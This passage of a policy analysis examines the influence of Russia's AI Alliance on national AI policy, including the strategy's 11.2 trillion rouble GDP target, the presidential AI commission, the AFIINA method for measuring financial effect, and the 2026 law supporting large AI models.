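The government was already using the GDP target before the decree. At the November 2022 conference that led to Pr-172, Deputy Prime Minister Chernyshenko expected AI to add "exactly 1 trillion rubles" within a couple of years, according to Interfax's *AI implementation in Russia's economy to bring 1-trln-ruble effect in coming years* (2022). Ten months later, at a government strategy session on AI, the expected gain was over 11 trillion rubles by 2030, as reported in *Russia's GDP to receive over $114.4 bln*.

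The government therefore had the figure by September 2023, almost five months before Putin signed the decree. The Alliance or one of its members may have helped calculate it, but the public evidence points to the government as its source.

The target is extremely ambitious, since going from 0.2 to 11.2 trillion roubles in eight years requires growth of about 65% a year. Federal funding was modest by comparison. At the September session, Mishustin announced 5.2 billion roubles for AI in 2024, according to Interfax's *Russia to spend over 5 bln rubles to support development of AI*.

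In May 2024 Chernyshenko said the economic effect already exceeded 1 trillion roubles, according to TASS's *Economic effect from introducing AI to surpass $10.9 bln*. This would be five times the 2022 baseline, but the two numbers may not measure the same thing, because officials speak of an "economic effect" and the target concerns GDP. The target's wording also varies in firmness. *Yuri Hohlov participated in a strategic foresight session on fundamental research* (2024), the Institute of the Information Society's account of a government session on 30 May 2024, gives the gain as "up to" 11.2 trillion roubles, which makes the target a ceiling.

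A 2025 forecast by HSE University's Institute for Statistical Studies and Economics of Knowledge is slightly higher, at 11.6 trillion roubles in 2030, and rises to 46.5 trillion in 2035. This gives the target some support, but HSE is not fully independent, because it had planned since 2022 to host the centre that monitors the strategy. The institute also found that only a relatively small share of enterprises were using AI successfully, and it expected mass adoption to take until about 2035.

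The government kept control of measuring progress. Dmitry Grigorenko, the deputy prime minister who took over AI policy in 2024, announced that a survey of organisations and public authorities would provide the data for the strategy's indicators, according to HSE's AI monitoring site.

### How much of the text came from the Alliance

The best evidence suggests that the economy ministry wrote the 2024 revision. Valeria Vorobyova worked there before she became the Alliance's director, and an AI Alliance Russia notice credits her with overseeing the strategy's development. The notice must refer to the 2024 version, because she became head of her department at the ministry only in 2022. She was working for the government at the time, so her role is not evidence that the Alliance influenced the revision.

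On the Alliance's website, managers of eight member companies praise the revised strategy, mostly for the parts closest to their own business. Alexey Shpilman of Gazprom Neft welcomes the inclusion of industry-specific generative models, which could produce technical drawings of new equipment. Svetlana Potapova of Severstal points to the shortage of specialists and suggests that companies help universities with real cases and joint courses. Alexander Vedyakhin, who chairs the supervisory board, sees spreading AI through the economy and social services as the main point.

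None of the eight claims to have written or proposed any of this. Their comments came after the decree, so they show that the members liked the result but don't show that they caused it. Putin had also settled Vedyakhin's main point in item 5, before the Alliance's consultation on the draft could begin. If the companies influenced that choice, they probably did so earlier, around Sberbank's conference in November 2022.

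The Alliance's tasks and the revised strategy match most closely on computing power. In November 2023 Putin asked for proposals on access to supercomputers, and the decree of February 2024 provides for discounted computing for researchers, students and start-ups. But when Putin made the request, he also announced that the new strategy was almost ready to sign. The provision was more likely already in the draft than based on proposals that the Alliance, the government and the Academy would have had to agree on within twelve weeks.

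Only Dmitry Markov, the executive director of MTS AI, goes beyond praise and asks for more frequent updates of the strategy, with the "mandatory involvement" of business and scientists. The 2019 text had already promised both, but the first revision still took more than four years. Markov's wording suggests that even a leading member did not consider the companies' place in the process secure.

He had some reason for this, since ten months after the decree ANO Digital Economy could still claim the coordinating role in paragraph 54 for its own working group. It could hardly have done so if the revision had named the Alliance as coordinator.

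## The Alliance's place in AI policy since 2025

Since 2025 Russia has gained a new AI project, a presidential commission on AI and a framework law on large AI models. Sberbank and Yandex have representatives on the commission, but there is no sign that the Alliance has its own seat. The Alliance claims a "key role" in drafting the law. Press reports confirm that business strongly influenced the text, but the only evidence of the Alliance's own role is its claim.

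### The new project and the government's AI centre

The first federal project ended in December 2024, and a new AI project linked to the Data Economy project followed it. By then responsibility was moving from the economy ministry, which had run the first project, to the Ministry of Digital Development. It is unclear whether the new project gives the Alliance any task.

In June 2025 the government created an AI centre, which Putin seems to have found too weak. *Establishment of a headquarters in Russia to lead the AI industry*, a note by the law firm KKMP, reports his remark that the government's analytical centre, formally under the digital ministry, lacked the administrative resources to manage the industry. He told the government and the presidential administration to create a headquarters that could set tasks, get results and check them. By 2030 all key industries were to use AI products,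 and most management and production processes were to involve AI assistants or agents.

Putin's complaint was about authority over other bodies, which the Alliance could not have provided because an association of companies cannot give orders to a ministry.

### Valeria Vorobyova's appointment

In March 2025 the Alliance hired Valeria Vorobyova as director. She came from the economy ministry department that had overseen the strategy's development and the first federal project. The Alliance says she has more than 18 years of experience in economics and finance at regional and federal level. At the ministry she led the drafting of several bills, including the law on technology policy that parliament adopted in December 2024.

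Her new job was to run the Alliance's main initiatives, help its members bring generative AI into business faster and develop foreign ties through the AI Alliance Network. The Alliance then had 17 member companies, and its industry clubs brought together more than 100 organisations. It also counted over 850 signatories of the AI Code of Ethics, more than twice the 383 organisations that the national portal listed for 2024. Different ways of counting probably explain part of that gap.

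Alexander Vedyakhin, the Sberbank executive who chairs the supervisory board, attributed the appointment to expertise. This is plausible, since few people knew the strategy and the federal project better, and the Alliance had spent 2023 working on presidential instructions whose deadlines and wording came from the same officials.

The appointment also brought the Alliance closer to the state. Vorobyova listed a "supportive regulatory environment" among her aims, and she had until recently been drafting regulation. A former department head knows which officials to call and how a bill moves between ministries. Such knowledge is a large part of the expertise this job requires, so it is hard to separate an appointment made for expertise from one made for government connections. Her contacts may have been somewhat less useful than they appear, because responsibility for AI policy was moving out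 of her old ministry when she left.

This does not make the Alliance a government body. Its board, led by a Sberbank executive, chose her, probably because the companies wanted access to officials. But Sberbank is state-owned, which makes the distinction between the companies and the state less clear.

### The presidential commission

The headquarters Putin wanted became the Commission on the Development of Artificial Intelligence Technologies. The Kremlin traces it to an instruction he gave after the AI Journey conference in November 2025. It is meant to set strategic approaches and coordinate how state policy on AI is made and carried out. The commission was formed in February 2026, and its remit covers the authorities, the Bank of Russia and other organisations, according to Kommersant's *Путин включил Чернышенко в комиссию по вопросам ИИ* (2026).

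Maxim Oreshkin, a deputy head of the presidential administration, and Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Grigorenko co-chaired the first meeting on 15 May 2026. Participants discussed international cooperation and how to sell Russian AI abroad, and made some practical decisions on both. They also reviewed work on the national plan for introducing AI. The Kremlin's account names Sberbank and Yandex as makers of products that rank among the best in the world, but does not mention the Alliance.

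The commission had planned to meet again in June but met on 15 July. Photographs in the Kremlin's *Meeting of the Commission on the Development of Artificial Intelligence Technologies* (2026) show German Gref of Sberbank, Tigran Khudaverdyan, an adviser to Yandex's chief executive, and Tatyana Kim, who runs the online marketplace Wildberries. The finance, industry and digital ministers also attended. The captions list each businessperson's company post but no role in the Alliance.

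Kommersant confirms that the commission includes representatives of Sber and Yandex, which attendance at a meeting alone would not prove. In July 2026 AI Alliance Russia wrote that the heads of its member companies sit on the "Presidential AI Task Force", its English name for the commission, and lead key working groups. The Alliance was advertising its influence and would hardly have left out a seat of its own, so it most likely does not have one.

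Business has a smaller formal role in leading the commission than it had in the government's 2019 AI subcommittee, which Gref co-chaired. Both of the commission's co-chairs are officials. But the commission answers to the president, so a seat on it may matter more than chairing a subcommittee.

Personal ties between the commission and Sberbank, the company with the most at stake in AI policy, grew closer in autumn 2026. Grigorenko, who had coordinated that policy, left the government in October and became a deputy chairman of Sberbank's management board, where Vedyakhin is first deputy chairman. On 26 November Putin removed Grigorenko from the commission and made Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Chernyshenko co-chair. Vorobyova had made a similar move a year and a half earlier, but Grigorenko was far more senior and went to the bank itself.

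### Instruction Pr-22 and the national plan

On 3 January 2026 Putin approved list of instructions No. Pr-22, which followed the same AI Journey conference. The list calls for a national plan to introduce AI in the economy, social services and public administration from 2027 to 2030, at both federal and regional level. The 2024 revision of the strategy had already made adoption across all sectors a main task, and the plan is supposed to turn that task into a programme for ministries and regions.

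Grigorenko said on 8 October that the government would adopt the national AI plan by the end of the month, according to a headline on the state news site Vesti. By 24 November the plan was still a draft, which Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin announced at a government strategy session. In Vesti's *В России подготовили национальный план по внедрению искусственного интеллекта* (2026), Mishustin promises lower costs for business, better goods and services, and more competitive industries. He also calls for wider use of AI agents, which can carry out complex tasks in many steps, and for closer attention to cybersecurity when organisations use them.

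Mishustin presented the draft plan as the government's work, and the Kremlin had described the commission as reviewing its progress. Alliance members on the commission could comment on the plan. The Alliance had a stronger formal position in 2023, when five of the twelve items in Pr-172 named it.

### What the Alliance offers businesses

In July 2026, at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference, Vedyakhin told the Chinese news outlet Sina Finance that the Alliance was a "mechanism for accelerating the adoption of AI" and was ready to share its experience with foreign partners, including Chinese companies and regulators. The Alliance's summary of the interview is promotional, but some of the products it lists are easy to identify.

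The six industry clubs are supposed to agree on common approaches to AI and on standards for using it in their sectors. Companies outside the Alliance can also take part. The clearest result so far comes from the finance club, which worked with the FinTech Association on a method for measuring what AI earns or saves a company.

On 31 July 2026 the Alliance opened a free catalogue of AI cases. *Альянс в сфере ИИ запустил «Витрину кейсов»* (2026), its press release, advertises "dozens" of finished projects and more than 5,000 possible uses, so nearly all the entries are ideas for projects. They are sorted by field, including farming, healthcare, finance and logistics. The Alliance calls the catalogue Russia's first open online resource of its kind, although the Alliance already had a library of AI projects by the end of 2020. The catalogue would also suit the yearly handbook of best practices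 that Putin recommended in 2023, but the Alliance has presented it as a new product.

The Alliance has had more direct success in schools. In February 2026 the education ministry added "Introduction to Artificial Intelligence", a textbook the Alliance published with the Prosveshchenie group, to its federal list (AI Alliance, 2026). Pupils in grades 5 to 9 could use it from that September. This is one of the few cases in which an official act, the ministry's Order No. 973, gives effect to something the Alliance itself produced. The textbook also continues the educational work with which the Alliance began.

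### How AFIINA measures a financial effect

AFIINA, the AI Financial Impact Atlas, is the Alliance's planned method for measuring the financial effect of AI in every sector. It grew out of the finance club's method. Companies signed a memorandum recognising that method at AI Journey in November 2025, according to the AI Alliance's *The first industry methodology for assessing the financial impact of AI implementation* (2025). The finance club's method includes calculators and is meant to give banks a common standard for judging investments in AI.

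AI Alliance (2026) published the main steps after a meeting at Alfa-Bank in June. A company first estimates a "world without AI", meaning the results it would have had without the system. The effect is the difference between its actual results and that estimate. If a bank's yearly cost of handling complaints falls from 100 million to 80 million roubles after it introduces AI, but would have fallen to 90 million anyway, the effect is 10 million roubles.

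The method sorts effects into eight types and links them to the profit and loss account or the balance sheet. This should exclude benefits that never reach the accounts, such as staff time that an AI system saves but the company does not use. Other rules stop companies from counting the same gain twice, for example when two AI systems contribute to one sale.

The company then compares the effect with the cost, using three standard financial measures:

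- return on investment, which is the effect minus the cost, divided by the cost;
- net present value, or −C + Σ Eₜ/(1 + r)ᵗ, where C is the initial cost, Eₜ the net effect in year t and r the discount rate;
- the payback period, which is the time until the accumulated effect covers the initial cost.

The result depends heavily on the first step, because a company cannot observe what its costs would have been without AI. In the example above, a company that assumes its costs would have stayed at 100 million roubles doubles its calculated effect. Nikita Khudov, the Alliance's deputy director, argued in *Эффект искусственного интеллекта* (2025) that companies need a single, "independent" and reproducible way to measure AI's financial effect. Common formulas make results easier to reproduce, but the results are not independent as long as companies assess their own projects by a method that their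 own association wrote.

The Alliance puts Sber's effect from AI at 475 billion roubles a year. That is about 4% of the strategy's goal of 11.2 trillion roubles for 2030, but the two figures measure different things. If AI helps one bank win customers from another, the first bank records a gain, but GDP may not change. Adding up the results of every company in AFIINA would therefore not show how close Russia is to the goal. The government plans to measure the strategy's indicators through its own survey, though companies that adopt AFIINA could well use it to answer.

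### The AI law

Putin signed the law "On Support for the Development of AI Technologies" in July 2026. It had started as a stricter bill on regulating AI. Kapranov, a journalist at the government newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta, compared the versions in *Правительство представило новую версию закона об ИИ* (2026):

| Subject | Earlier drafts | Version of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose in the title | Regulation | Support |
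| Length | 21 articles | 13 articles |
| Scope | AI in general | Large foundation models with over 1 billion parameters |
| Duties of operators, owners and users | Included | Removed |
| "Trusted" models | Separate category with a register | Removed |
| Training only on Russian data | Required | Not required |
| Cross-border AI | Banned | Ban removed |

Parameters are the numbers a model adjusts as it learns. The threshold leaves out many smaller tools, such as computer vision systems. Removing "trusted" models departs from the 2024 strategy, which required trusted AI for risky uses. Government staff told Kapranov that security rules already cover software for critical infrastructure.

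The law creates two categories of favoured models. Goncharuk's *Путин подписал рамочный закон о регулировании ИИ* (2026) reports that "national" models may include open foreign components, while "sovereign" models may use only Russian ones. Both must conform to Russian law and "traditional spiritual and moral values". The law also allows developers to train Russian models on publicly available material without infringing copyright. According to the State Duma's *Принят закон о развитии технологий искусственного интеллекта в России* (2026), developers of both kinds can receive state support, including access to training data.

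The bill became law in about a month. The government submitted it on 25 June, Vedomosti (2026) reported, and the Duma passed it on 8 July. The Federation Council approved it on 17 July and the official portal published the signed law on 26 July, according to Vesti. The main provisions took effect on 1 September, iXBT (2026) reported. Government by-laws will set out much of the detail. Duma speaker Vyacheslav Volodin said deputies would return to the main provisions before the end of the year.

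### Who influenced the law

Descriptions of the Alliance's role in the bill differ even within one announcement. AI Alliance Russia calls it a "key role", while Vedyakhin, quoted in the same text, calls it "important". Both say the Alliance presented a joint position on behalf of business, but neither identifies a provision it proposed.

Independent reports support the broader claim that officials listened to companies. The radio station Business FM headlined its June report *«Многие опасения бизнеса были услышаны»* ("Many of business's concerns were heard", 2026) and described the new version as much softer. Most of the changes in the table favour developers. But the business representative Kapranov quotes is Chulpan Gossamova, who heads ANO Digital Economy, the Alliance's rival to coordinate business. Grigorenko was the official who oversaw the drafting.

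One provision of the law, which promises developers of favoured models access to training data, matches an earlier task of the Alliance. In 2023 Putin recommended that the Alliance propose ways to give developers access to anonymised personal data. The match suggests that the Alliance may have influenced the provision, but any company that trains large models would have wanted such access.

Critics thought the largest companies had gained too much. In early July, Natalya Kasperskaya, president of the InfoWatch group, and others argued that the bill failed to protect citizens' rights, left key terms unclear and could entrench the biggest players, according to Business FM. After the vote, Kasperskaya said the law had been adopted with a speed unprecedented for the IT industry and ignored experts' views. Musicians, record labels and book publishers had asked for payment when developers train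 models on their work, but the copyright provision went against them.

German Klimenko, who chairs the council of the Digital Economy Development Fund, disagreed, telling Business FM that the law would not hand the AI market to Yandex and Sber. He said large companies would get only critical infrastructure, and everyone else had got what they wanted. He may be right about the market as a whole, because small models fall outside the law. But critical infrastructure is a valuable exception, and few Russian companies can build a large model from domestic components alone.

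The Alliance probably presented a common position, and its members clearly had access to the people writing the bill. It is unknown how much that position added to what Sberbank, Yandex and ANO Digital Economy could achieve by themselves.

### The update proposed in November 2026

At AI Journey on 26 November 2026, Putin proposed updating the National Strategy. He said AI had reached a new level of independence, and that Russia had to reorganise management, production, the economy and social services so that people and autonomous systems could work together. The update would respond to agents, whereas the 2024 revision had responded mainly to generative models. It would also roughly follow the three-year schedule that the strategy has set since 2019.

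Kommersant's *Путин предложил обновить национальную стратегию по ИИ* (2026) says the strategy runs to 2036, but its closing summary of the strategy's history gives the end date as 2030. That summary lists only the 2019 original and the 2024 update. The next day, Chernyshenko said the government would update the strategy and that it contained the 11.2 trillion rouble goal for 2030, according to the news agency Prime (2026), which also gives 2036 as the end date. He was evidently talking about the 2024 text. A later act may have extended the strategy, or officials may intend 2036 as the end date of the next version. So far, 2030 is the only end date known to be set by decree.

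Chernyshenko also described the goal as "at least" 11.2 trillion roubles, so the "up to" of 2024 has become a minimum.

Kommersant wrote that Putin proposed adjusting the national plan, but Звезда's *Путин предложил обновить Нацстратегию развития ИИ до 2036 года* (2026) quotes him calling for its approval, which fits a plan still in draft. He asked the presidential commission to take charge of the matter. In 2023 he had told the government and his administration to include the Alliance in drafting the strategy's amendments. This time Sberbank and Yandex can take part through their own representatives on the commission, and the Alliance may have to rely on them.
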